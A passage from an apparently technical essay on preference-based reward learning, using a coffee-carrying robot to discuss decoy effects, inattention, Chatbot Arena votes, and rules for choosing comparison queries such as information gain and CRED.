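Route D would be a decoy if it were added to the question "A or B?". B is at least as good as D in every respect, but A isn't, because A is slower than D. The Bradley-Terry formula, extended to three options, predicts that the owner will choose A 72% of the time, B 27% and D 1%. In this prediction, D takes a few choices from both A and B without changing the ratio between them. If adding D instead moved ten percentage points from A to B, the log-odds of A over B would fall from 1 to about 0.5, and the robot would underestimate how much more distance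 matters than speed.

An ordinary preference query has only two options, so it can't include a decoy. Decoys become a risk when people rank several answers or pick the best of three. The risk may also depend on how the options are presented. In 2014, two teams (Frederick, Lee and Baskin; Yang and Lynn) reported that decoys usually worked when people read the attributes as numbers, but rarely when they looked at pictures or read descriptions. People who watch a video of a robot may therefore be less susceptible to decoys than people who read a table of its speeds and distances.

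### Choosing and rejecting

Eldar Shafir argued in *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993) that asking people which of two options they would choose gives different information from asking which they would reject, even though rejecting one option amounts to choosing the other. In one problem, some people were asked which of two parents should be awarded custody of a child, and others which should be denied it. One parent was average in every way, while the other had notable strengths and weaknesses. People awarding custody looked for reasons in favour of a parent and people denying it looked for reasons against, so most people in each group picked the second parent.

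*Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems gave results similar to the original, two gave opposite results, and four showed no effect. The overall effect was −0.01 standard deviations, compared with a modest 0.32 in the original. *Choosing rejecting and closely replicating 30 years later*, a 2024 reply, objects that a close replication can mislead if the meaning of the materials has changed since the original study. Even if so, an effect that depends so much on the materials gives an engineer little reason to expect that "Which route should the robot avoid?" will bring out different values from "Which route should it take?".

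### Differences that people miss

In all these experiments people could easily see the relevant features. A person who compares two long answers from a language model may overlook the most important one. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing models this by changing the Bradley-Terry formula to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta+\beta\,\Delta R$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the difference in reward that the person would see if they took everything relevant into account. Earlier, β was one person's consistency, but now it measures how much attention the person gives this particular pair, so it can vary from question to question. η is a default lean towards one option, which might come from that option's position on the screen. The idea comes from economists' work on *rational inattention*, in which people stop gathering information when it takes more effort than it is worth. In the simplest version, β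 is 1 divided by the cost of information. Xing assumes the formula describes how often people choose each option and doesn't fully derive it from that theory.

An even split can now mean that the options are about equally good, like routes C and E, or that one is much better in a way that takes effort to see, as when an accurate answer is compared with a fluent one that contains a subtle error. Xing describes the first kind of question as hard because the options are close, and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats both as a small difference in reward.

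In the coffee example, the owner should choose A over D 98% of the time. If they overlook the cup, they compare only A's distance with D's speed and choose A 73% of the time. Someone might well miss the cup here, because three things differ at once, but notice it in "A or C?", where only the speed and the cup differ. We can work out what the robot would infer in each case from unlimited answers:

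| When the owner notices the cup | A over B | A over C | A over D | Inferred weights (speed, distance, cup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 73% | 88% | 98% | 1, 2, 3 |
| Never | 73% | 27% | 73% | 1, 2, 0 |
| Only in "A or C?" | 73% | 88% | 73% | −2, −1, 0 |

If the owner never notices the cup, the robot takes route C and spills the coffee. If the owner notices it in one question but not another, the result is worse, because the robot infers that the owner likes slow routes that pass close by and takes route E. All three sets of weights fit their answers perfectly, so the robot can't tell from those answers that anything is wrong. A fourth question, between C and E, would reveal the problem. The weights in the last row predict that the owner would choose C only 5% of the time, but the real owner would choose it 50% of the time if they noticed the cup and 95% if they didn't. The robot would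 then know that something was wrong, but not which answers to distrust.

In Xing's terms, the owner gives "A or D?" a quarter of full attention, which shrinks the log-odds from 4 to 1. Attention alone can't explain the 27% in the second row, because β is never negative and so can weaken a preference but not reverse it. Overlooking a single feature can reverse a preference, and the formula can represent this reversal only as a default lean towards C.

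### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

The fitted ranking can be wrong even when most people choose the better option in every pair. In Xing's example, three items (X, Y and Z here) have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Nobody has a default lean, but the difference between Y and Z is obvious while X's advantages are hard to see.

| Question | True difference in reward | Attention (β) | Share choosing the better item |
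|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| X or Z | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Y or Z | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

If people answer the three questions equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores X at 0.98, Y at 1.11 and Z at 0. It ranks Y first, even though X won their direct comparison, because Y beats Z by a wide margin and X beats Z by a narrow one. The ranking depends on how often each foil is used, and the order is correct if "X or Y?" makes up more than about 42% of the questions.

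An engineer can detect the problem, because reward differences around a loop must sum to zero. Here the log-odds of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. If people attended equally to every pair, the sum would be zero, since equal attention only multiplies all the rewards by the same number. The test misses some distortions. If people lean towards familiar formats to the same degree in every comparison, the sum is still zero, and a Bradley-Terry model will treat that bias as part of the reward.

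Even if we rule out default leans, we can't identify the rewards. Xing proves that any rewards that agree with the majority in every pair fit the answers perfectly, given suitable levels of attention. The answers in the table fit rewards of 100, 1 and 0 as well as they fit 2, 1 and 0, so at best we can infer only the order of the rewards.

Low attention also makes answers less informative than they look. An answer carries $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ units of information about the reward difference, so halving someone's attention means collecting about four times as many answers. When an owner gives "A or D?" a quarter of their attention, each answer carries about 0.012 units, compared with 0.018 from an attentive owner, even though the inattentive owner's split of 73% to 27% looks more informative than the attentive owner's 98% to 2%. A robot that looks for questions with uncertain answers may end up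 asking about the differences its owner can't see.

### Evidence from chatbot votes and response times

Xing looked for such patterns in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The full dataset has 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. After excluding ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. A single score for each model left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, while chance alone would leave about 2.5% (p = 0.008).

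This is decent evidence against a single score per model, but the misfit is small, and the evidence is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). It's also poor evidence about attention, because the votes come from many people with different prompts, and combining people who disagree can produce the same kind of inconsistency. Xing found the largest excess for coding prompts, as one would expect if code is hard to judge, but that result was not significant on its own, and there was no excess for mathematics, which is also hard to judge.

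Xing suggests recording how long people take to answer. He reanalysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference, whereas the response times contained a little. The same difference in angle affected the most sensitive person's choices six times as much as the least sensitive person's.

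A robot might use response times to tell whether someone finds two options about equally good or has overlooked a difference between them, but this experiment can't show that this would work, because the difference between the bars was always on the screen. Someone who overlooks a tipped cup might answer quickly because they think they have seen everything, or slowly because they can't find a reason to choose.

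### Changing the question and keeping the foil

An engineer who wants people to notice the cup could tell them to look at it or, less directly, change how they interpret the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The participants learned these rules first, so the experimenters knew which rewards the participants were using.

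People then compared short clips of the game. In some pairs, one clip shows more points earned, for example by collecting coins, while the other shows better decisions, such as heading for a goal not yet reached. Most reward-learning programs assume that people choose the clip with more points, but others assume they choose the one with better decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people's answers towards one rule or the other.

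| What the researchers changed | People per group | Answers moved towards "more points" | Answers moved towards "better decisions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's score under the rule | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The first method requires knowing the true rewards in advance, so it is only a proof of concept. In the last method, one group saw the ordinary question, "Which path do you prefer?", another saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?". Van Fraassen's account of why-questions would predict an effect like this, because the contrast class is the same for all three groups but the relevance relation differs.

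Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the vehicle ended up, but the only significant shift was towards judging the decisions. The groups were small, and the tests counted answers rather than people, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results.

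Answers that fit the learner's assumption better are not always more useful. People trained to choose the clip with more points followed that rule much more closely, but the program learned worse rewards from their answers than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to an identifiability problem, meaning that the points within the clips did not determine the rewards.

### Building the foil's effects into the model

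In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues keep the questions the same and change the learner's model of the person. They assume that people have only a rough sense of how good each option is and of which option is better on each attribute, and that they combine the two to choose whatever seems best. This explains why a decoy works. The owner may be unsure how good route B is, but can easily see that it is at least as good as D on every attribute, which raises their estimate of B. Their estimate of A gets no comparable boost. The owner's values are the same with and without D, and using the comparison is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty.

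The researchers compared this model with the Bradley-Terry model on four sets of human choices. A version in which the available options also shift the weights reduced prediction error by 4% to 7% for hotels, rental properties and the shapes of voting districts. For cars, a simpler model with shifting weights did best. Another model, in which people look only at the features that vary most among the options, did no better than Bradley-Terry on any of the four sets.

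A model that predicts people's choices only slightly better can infer much more accurate rankings. In the voting-district data, people had judged which of two districts was more compact, and small groups had separately ranked larger sets of districts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the rankings inferred by the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.16 against the human rankings, while those from the basic version of the new model scored 0.62. This comparison used only six sets of rankings, and compactness is a judgment about shape, not a preference. Still, each question had only two options, so the foil's effects may be worth modelling even without decoys.

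### Whether there are fixed weights to find

De Peuter and colleagues treat people's values as stable and their choices as imperfect evidence of those values, and Xing also assumes a true reward behind the answers. On this view, a good foil differs from the other option in ways people can see, and a model of attention or comparison should correct for any remaining bias. Different foils that test the same value should then give the same weight for it. The CD players fit this view well, since one fact about sound distortion was enough to remove the preference reversal.

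In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks much of human preference is like the third umpire's calls.

His main evidence comes from gambles, including some on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both win 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But when they named a selling price for each bet, 88% set a higher price for the one with the large prize. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the other one higher. Missing information can't explain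 this, because people knew every probability and payoff. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Later researchers eliminated the effect in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That could mean that people discovered what they had wanted all along, or that they learned to be consistent.

If Slovic is right, the robot can't find the correct weight for the cup by looking for an undistorted foil, because different foils help produce different weights. It would be sensible to use foils like the alternatives the robot will really face, since its owner will have to live with those choices. If two reasonable foils give different weights, the robot should treat them as a range of acceptable answers rather than average out the difference as noise, because an average would suggest a precision that the owner's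 values don't have.

A third position is that people's reasons can properly depend on what else is available. In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, because taking the last one would be rude, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest's preference between an apple and nothing has reversed, yet the guest has made no mistake. Sen also pointed out that a menu can carry information. You might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but decline it if they also offer cocaine.

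Both things could happen with the coffee robot. When a visitor is in the room, its owner might be happy with route B if it is the only quick way to bring coffee, but embarrassed to pick it when the more considerate route A is also on the screen. Offering D would show the owner that the robot could rush past someone with a tipped cup, which might make the owner want more distance on every route. Franz Dietrich and Christian List's formal theory of such choices distinguishes cases where the context changes which properties a person cares about from cases where the person cares about a property of the context itself, such as whether an apple is the last one. An engineer could handle the second kind by adding "less considerate than another option" to the list of features. The robot would then need to vary this feature too, by offering B sometimes with A and sometimes without it.

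Each of these positions may be right about some people and some questions. One way to tell which applies is to show the person what happened and ask whether they want to change their answer. An owner who had overlooked the cup would want to change it, while Sen's guest would not and could explain why. The gamblers are the difficult case, because some kept to their inconsistent answers even when this let the experimenters take money from them repeatedly.

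## Rules for choosing the foil

Even if the coffee robot's owner has steady weights and notices every difference between two routes, the robot must still decide which route to offer alongside A. Researchers have proposed several rules for this, which often pick different routes.

To compare them, suppose the robot already knows that speed has a weight of 1 and distance a weight of 2, and is unsure only what weight to give the cup. In one version, it thinks this weight is equally likely to be 0 or 3, so it doesn't know whether its owner minds spills. In the other, it thinks the weight is equally likely to be 3 or 6, so it knows that the owner minds but not how much.

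### Minimal pairs and near-ties

The simplest rule is to offer a minimal pair, in which the feature difference Δ has only one nonzero entry. For route A, the foil that does this is E. But the rule doesn't account for what the robot already knows, and the robot would learn only about distance from E. A minimal pair for the cup would need a route that is slow, stays clear of the person and tips the cup, but this kitchen doesn't have one.

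Another rule is to choose a near-tie, a pair of options with large differences that roughly cancel out, so the person likes them about equally. Designers of choice experiments, surveys in which economists ask people to choose between products, call this *utility balance*. If $\hat w$ is the robot's best guess at the weights, the foil should have large entries in Δ but a small value of $|\hat w\cdot\Delta|$. Under the true weights, that foil is B, whose reward is one point below A's. If the robot guesses 1.5 for the cup, halfway between 0 and 3, the foil is C, whose estimated reward is half a point below A's.

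The robot learns little from an answer it can already predict. This is the usual argument for near-ties, but it doesn't account for how much the options differ.

### How large a difference to show

Suppose two options differ in a single feature by an amount $t$, and the feature's weight is $w$. On the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the better option with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-wt})$. The information matrix from earlier then shrinks to a single number, the information that one answer gives about $w$:

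$$I(t)=t^2\,p(1-p)$$

Increasing $t$ makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. We find the best compromise by setting the derivative to zero, which gives $wt\tanh(wt/2)=2$. The solution is $wt\approx2.4$, at which the person picks the better option about 92% of the time.

Suppose the robot could tip the cup by any amount, where 1 is the tilt on route C. The cup's true weight is 3, so the best tilt is 0.8.

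| Difference in tilt | How often the owner picks the more upright cup | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 0.049 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.045 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.010 |

The question with the most uncertain answer is the worst in the table. The robot would need about 20 times as many answers at a tilt of 0.1 as at 0.8. If one answer in ten is random, the best value of $wt$ falls to about 2, and the owner then picks the better option 84% of the time, still far from the 50% of a tie.

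With a single feature, the robot can only get close to a tie by making the difference tiny, but with two features it can set one large difference against another. For example, it could compare an upright cup with a tipped one that arrives faster by three units of speed. These options tie because three units of speed at a weight of 1 are worth as much as one unit of tilt at a weight of 3. $p(1-p)$ then reaches its maximum of 0.25, while the difference in tilt is still 1. If the robot knows the weight of speed, each answer gives 0.25 units of information about the cup, five times as much as the best minimal pair. Doubling both differences would keep the tie and quadruple the information.

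This works because large differences magnify errors in the robot's guess. If the cup's weight were really 4, the owner would choose the upright cup 73% of the time, or 88% with the differences doubled. A near-tie therefore helps the robot learn how people trade one feature against another. It doesn't reveal how large the weights are overall, since a tie remains when all of them are multiplied by ten. The robot would need a question with a somewhat favored option to learn the overall size, but it can choose a route without knowing it.

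### Volume removal

Both calculations require a rough estimate of the weights. The robot can instead score each question by how much the answer is likely to change the robot's probability distribution over the weights.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposes choosing the question that removes the most volume from the set of possible weights $w$. If people never made mistakes, the best question would cut this set in half. Because people do make mistakes, an answer makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. The robot multiplies the probability of each $w$ by $P(q\mid w)$, the chance that someone with those weights would give answer $q$. The probabilities then sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed.

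Let $\bar p(q)$ be the chance of answer $q$ averaged over everything the robot considers possible. The expected volume removed is

$$1-\sum_q \bar p(q)^2$$

For two options this equals $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is largest when the robot assigns both answers equal probability. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how many questions the method needs. In simulated driving, the method found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or chose them only from existing trajectories.

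Bıyık and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this rule. If the robot offers A and an exact copy of A, each answer has a 50% chance under every set of weights. Either answer therefore halves the probability of every set, and the robot counts half of the volume as removed. But once it rescales the probabilities to total 1, they are the same as before.

The proof shows that no question with $K$ options can score more than $1-1/K$, and that identical options reach this limit. One line of the printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging them over the weights, whereas the robot's formula averages first. The limit holds in either order, because the squares of $K$ probabilities that add up to 1 always add up to at least $1/K$. But the order affects which other questions reach the limit. For example, if half of the possible weights imply one answer with certainty and the other half imply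 the other, the question scores 1/2, the maximum for two options, when we average first, but 0 when we square first. Averaging first is correct, so identical options get the highest possible score, but other questions can too. The paper's examples are consistent with this.

In practice, robots using volume removal rarely offer two identical options, because the search usually ends on a question that is better than similar ones but isn't the best overall. Bıyık and colleagues remark that the method works because of this imperfect search.

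### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing the question with the highest *information gain*:

$$I(w;q)=H(q)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the possible weights. The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person finds obvious. With two copies of A, the robot and the person are both completely unsure, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

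We can score each foil for route A under both rules:

| Foil for A | Volume removed (cup 0 or 3) | Information gain in bits (cup 0 or 3) | Volume removed (cup 3 or 6) | Information gain in bits (cup 3 or 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

If the cup's weight is either 0 or 3, both rules favour C once we exclude the copy. An owner with a weight of 0, who doesn't mind spills, would choose C 73% of the time, while an owner with a weight of 3 would choose A 88% of the time. They lean in opposite directions because the known value of speed offsets part of the cup's value. C is also more informative than a minimal pair for the cup, which would yield 0.21 bits if the kitchen had one.

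If the weight is 3 or 6, the rules select different foils. Volume removal and the near-tie rule both select B, although the owner's choice between A and B has nothing to do with the cup. Information gain still selects C, but the gain is small because both kinds of owner would nearly always choose A. The robot would learn more by dropping A and asking "C or E?", which yields 0.21 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets. Simulated people gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers when the robot used information gain, and 5.1 to 6.0 when it used volume removal. The robot also learned faster with information gain. The researchers also tested both rules on real people, 15 in simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule without knowing which rule had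 produced each question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two tasks where they also compared the robot's final behaviour, they preferred the behaviour it had learned from those questions.

Both rules look only one question ahead. This loses little for information gain, because a robot using that rule gets at least 95% as much information as the best possible plan if the robot can ask three times as many questions.

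### Offering what a rival hypothesis would choose

Information gain ranks questions, but a robot also needs some questions to rank. Bıyık and colleagues scored 500,000 pairs of random movements, and few random movements look like anything a person would want. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, generate better candidates by asking what the robot would do if each of several guesses about the person were true. The program works in five steps:

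1. Draw many sets of weights from the robot's current distribution.
2. Keep a few that point in very different directions.
3. For each of these, work out the best trajectory as if those weights were the true ones.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these trajectories.
5. Show the person the pair with the highest gain.

The coffee robot's best route is A if the cup's weight is 3 and C if it is 0, so the rule makes C the foil. Each route is what some plausible owner would want, so the answer directly informs what the robot should do.

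Route A is best whether the cup's weight is 3 or 6, so the rule produces no foil. The robot doesn't need one in this kitchen, since it should take A either way. But the difference could matter in another kitchen, so CRED also searches over environments. It proposes an environment, finds the best pair of trajectories in it, and records the information gain. It then uses the results so far to choose the next environment, favouring those whose predicted gain is high or very uncertain. After a fixed number of tries, it shows the person the best pair it has found.

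The coffee robot could imagine a kitchen where tipping the cup saves four units of speed instead of one. A person with a cup weight of 3 would then accept the spill 73% of the time, and a person with a weight of 6 would accept it 12% of the time. The robot would gain 0.30 bits from the answer instead of 0.05. Imagined kitchens also help when a real kitchen doesn't contain the foil the robot needs, at least if people judge imagined kitchens the way they judge real ones.

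Tung and colleagues tested CRED on ten simulated people with very different weights. In the first task, the robot landed a spacecraft, and CRED could change the wind. In the second, it carried coffee over a cluttered table, and CRED could rearrange the objects. In the third, it delivered food, and CRED could change the street surfaces. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned rewards, which reached 0.998 for landing, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for delivery. Accuracy passed 0.95 within four questions for landing and ten for the table, and leveled off after about 16 for delivery.

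The CRED paper compares its method with two other ways of generating candidates. One used random movements. The other used the movements that looked best under the robot's average guess about the person's preferences, with some random variation. It stopped finding useful questions after about eight, probably because all its candidates came from the same guess, and its accuracy stalled at about 0.6. Removing either part of CRED made learning slower or less accurate. Choosing environments at random was also worse than searching for them, except in the delivery task, where random movements in random environments did about as well as CRED. Those movements varied more because they didn't have to reach the customer, but people later found them harder to judge.

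The researchers then had 25 people answer six questions per task with each of three methods. The table gives median results. People rated their mental workload and how easy it was to choose, and the study reports these ratings for both tasks together.

| | CRED | Random movements in random environments | Robot's average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, coffee on the table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
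| Accuracy, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant except for its lead over random movements on the coffee task. These are good results for six questions. But the researchers wanted to know the right answer in advance, so they told people what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. The study therefore shows that CRED can recover a preference people have clearly in mind. People with vaguer preferences might find an imagined street harder to judge. CRED also needs a lot of computation because it plans several trajectories in every environment it considers.

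### Choosing questions for a purpose

The best foil also depends on what the learner will use the weights for. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) consider a learner that wants to predict the winner of each pair in a fixed list. Standard methods select the pair with the most uncertain reward difference, which Zhao and Jun point out can waste questions. If the learner knows that A beats D by between 2 and 6 points, it already knows the winner, even though its estimate is imprecise. A question about a pair with a difference between −0.5 and 1 is more useful because either option could still win.

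Their simpler rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{(uncertainty about the difference)}-|\text{estimated difference}|$$

To show how many answers this can save, they use an example with $d$ minimal pairs, one for each feature. All the weights are 1 except one, which is a small $\varepsilon$. A rule based on uncertainty alone needs a number of answers proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, because it keeps selecting questions about every pair until the hardest one is settled. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 features and a small weight of 0.1, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

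They also analyse a more elaborate method and prove that the main term in the number of questions it needs is close to the minimum for any method. If no pair is more lopsided than 98% to 2%, the two differ by a factor of at most about seven, again leaving out logarithms. For the proof to hold, the method has to ask all its main questions a second time at the end, because the statistical guarantee doesn't cover questions the learner chose based on earlier answers.

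This result favours near-ties partly because the learner's goal is to get every pair right, so it must spend most of its effort on pairs where a mistake matters very little to the person. A coffee robot that only has to find the best route doesn't need to know whether C is slightly better than E.

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses a rule that fits the question to the goal more directly. Clinicians compare pairs of medical outcomes, and the program picks the pair whose answer should give the most information about the treatment effect the researchers want to estimate. It builds the pairs from outcomes that real patients had, so the clinicians never have to judge an impossible outcome. A coffee robot could likewise pick the question that should give the most information about which route is best. If it knew the cup's weight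 was 3 or 6, every question would score zero and it could stop asking. Merker and colleagues instead focus the questions by starting with a distribution that is wide only for the features that earlier teaching left unresolved.

These methods mostly assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. Information gain is hard to calculate for a neural network, which has too many parameters to keep a distribution over all of them. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) address this by tracking uncertainty in only 200 directions. They tested their method and four existing ones on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each. They also tried three rules for choosing questions. Information gain was the only one that did at least as well as random questions with all five methods, so choosing questions by uncertainty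 isn't always better than choosing at random. A simulated person with a single reward function answered the questions in these tests. None of the methods predicted answers well when they came from a crowd of real people, who disagreed with one another.

### Asking the person for the foil

In all of these methods, the robot chooses both options. It could instead show one option and ask the person for the smallest change that would reverse their judgment. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a learner could gain from such answers. In its model, the learner asks whether an item belongs to a category and gets the answer and a *contrastive example*, an item with the opposite answer. In the most helpful version, the contrastive example is the nearest such item.

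Suppose an acceptable route must have certain features from a list of 20, and the robot has to find out which. It needs 20 yes-or-no questions in the worst case. With contrastive examples, it can ask about a route that has none of the features, and the human answers with the nearest acceptable route. That route has exactly the required features, so one question is enough.

The same idea applies to reward weights. Each preference query can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its feature differences. A flat surface, on which the two options tie, separates the queries where the person prefers the first option from those where they prefer the second. The shortest path from any point to this surface runs along the direction of the weights. For "A or D?", the feature difference is (−1, 1, 1), and the nearest tie is at about (−1.29, 0.43, 0.14). Subtracting the tie from the query gives (0.29,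 0.57, 0.86), which is proportional to 1 : 2 : 3, so a single answer would reveal all the ratios the coffee robot needs.

No real person could give that answer, because they would have to adjust three features at once, in exactly the right proportions, until they were indifferent. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows for imprecise contrasts. If the contrast is off by a tenth of the distance between the original question and the tie, the learner will wrongly predict the answers to at most about 3% of all possible questions. The paper also assumes that contrasts become more precise, even relative to this distance, as the original question gets closer to a tie. Under that assumption, one question is still enough if it starts close enough to a tie. People might be better at adjusting options they already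 find nearly equal, but this is an assumption, not a finding. Neither paper allows for a person who answers the original question wrongly.

Mansouri and colleagues also show how easily contrastive examples can become useless. If the list of 20 features gains one more that reverses the verdict, making acceptable routes unacceptable and vice versa, the nearest contrast can always be the same route with only that feature changed. This contrast tells the learner nothing about the other features, so the learner needs 20 questions again. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, but people may do something similar. If the robot asks for the smallest change that would make route A unacceptable, the owner might always answer "if it hit me".

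The results also assume that the learner knows how the contrast was chosen. The contrast is informative largely because the learner can reason that the owner would have offered a closer item if there were one. If the owner just names the first bad route that comes to mind, this reasoning fails, much as it does when a robot assumes the wrong choice set.

### Questions that people find hard or strange

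One objection to choosing questions by formula is that the questions suit the robot and not the person. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Under volume removal, the robot splits the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would be very useful, but the person can't tell the two speeds apart.

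Their reply is that information gain already avoids such questions, because it subtracts the person's uncertainty. They also add an "about equal" answer, which made simulated people give fewer wrong answers, and a way of charging for questions. The robot subtracts a cost from the information gain of each question and stops when even the best one isn't worth its cost. One of their cost formulas favours questions that are close to minimal pairs:

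$$c=\varepsilon-|\Delta_{\text{largest}}|+|\Delta_{\text{second largest}}|$$

Here ε is a fixed penalty for asking any question. For route A, the penalty is ε − 1 with E as the foil and ε with B, C or D. The reduction of 1 for E would outweigh any advantage another foil could have, because one comparison gives at most 1 bit, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) notes. Unless an engineer scaled the reduction down, the coffee robot would keep asking about distance after it had learned the answer.

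The reply is convincing for differences that are too small to matter, and the experiments with real people support it. The reply is less convincing for differences that people overlook. Information gain uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict which questions a person will find easy, so it rates "A or D?" as easy even if the owner doesn't notice the tipped cup. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person.

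A question can also be easy to answer and still look arbitrary. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare carrying them low and stacking them properly with carrying them high and not stacking them at all. The robot needs to learn only the height, but the question makes it seem not to have learned where the dishes go.

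Habibian and colleagues model what people infer from the robot's questions. If a feature varies between the two options, people assume the robot is unsure about it, and if both options handle it well, they assume the robot has learned it. A robot designed only to make this clear would show two similar trajectories that both stack the dishes correctly but carry them at varying heights. The varying height shows the person what the robot is unsure about, but the robot couldn't learn from either answer whether to carry the dishes high or low. As a compromise, the robot asks the person to compare carrying the dishes low throughout with starting high and coming down to stack them.

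In the simulations and user studies, robots that used only information gain revealed no more about what they had learned than robots that asked random questions, and robots that tried only to be clear learned no more than the random ones. Robots that balanced the two aims learned as quickly as those that used only information gain, and also kept people informed. For the coffee robot, C is the better foil for both aims. Offering it with A shows that the robot has learned to stay away from the person, while offering D with A would suggest that it hasn't.

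### Features missing from the list

A more serious objection is that all these rules depend on the robot's list of features. If a feature isn't on the list, the robot has no weight for it to be uncertain about, so none of the rules will lead it to choose a foil to learn how much the person cares about that feature.

Suppose the coffee robot's list contains speed and distance but not the cup. "B or C?" then looks like a minimal pair, because both routes are quick and only C stays clear of the person. The owner chooses B 73% of the time because it keeps the cup upright. The robot infers a weight of −1 for distance, which would mean the owner likes it to pass close by.

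Information gain would also steer the robot away from the question that could expose the problem. If the robot doesn't account for the cup, routes B and D look identical to it, since both are quick and pass too close. It would expect to learn nothing from "B or D?" and would never ask. Volume removal tends to favor identical options, so a robot using it might ask that question by accident. The owner would then choose B 95% of the time, when the robot expected an even split.

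A neural network that learns from video doesn't need a list of features, so it could in principle detect a tipped cup even if no engineer had thought of one. But it can learn only from what the camera records, and information gain counts only the uncertainty that the network represents. In Zhou and Biyik's method, this is uncertainty in 200 directions, all of which the program fixes before it starts choosing questions.

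A less demanding option is to use a few questions to check the list. The robot could mix in some random pairs, or offer pairs it believes are equal. If it asked "B or D?" five times and the owner chose B every time, it would have good reason to suspect that the list was missing something, because this would happen only 3% of the time if the routes were equal to the owner. Most such questions would teach the robot nothing, and the owner might well find them pointless. Even when they worked, the robot would learn only that B had some advantage over D, not that the advantage was an upright cup.

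## Asking why, and naming the features that matter

A robot whose list of features omits the cup can discover that a feature is missing, but not which one. Its owner could tell it by explaining a choice. If the robot asks "B or C?" and the owner replies "B, because C would spill my coffee", the robot learns the missing feature from one answer.

### What a reason adds to a choice

If the list is complete, the value of a reason depends on the foil.

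| Choice | Likely reason | What the reason adds |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | "It stays clear of me" | Nothing, since this is A's only advantage |
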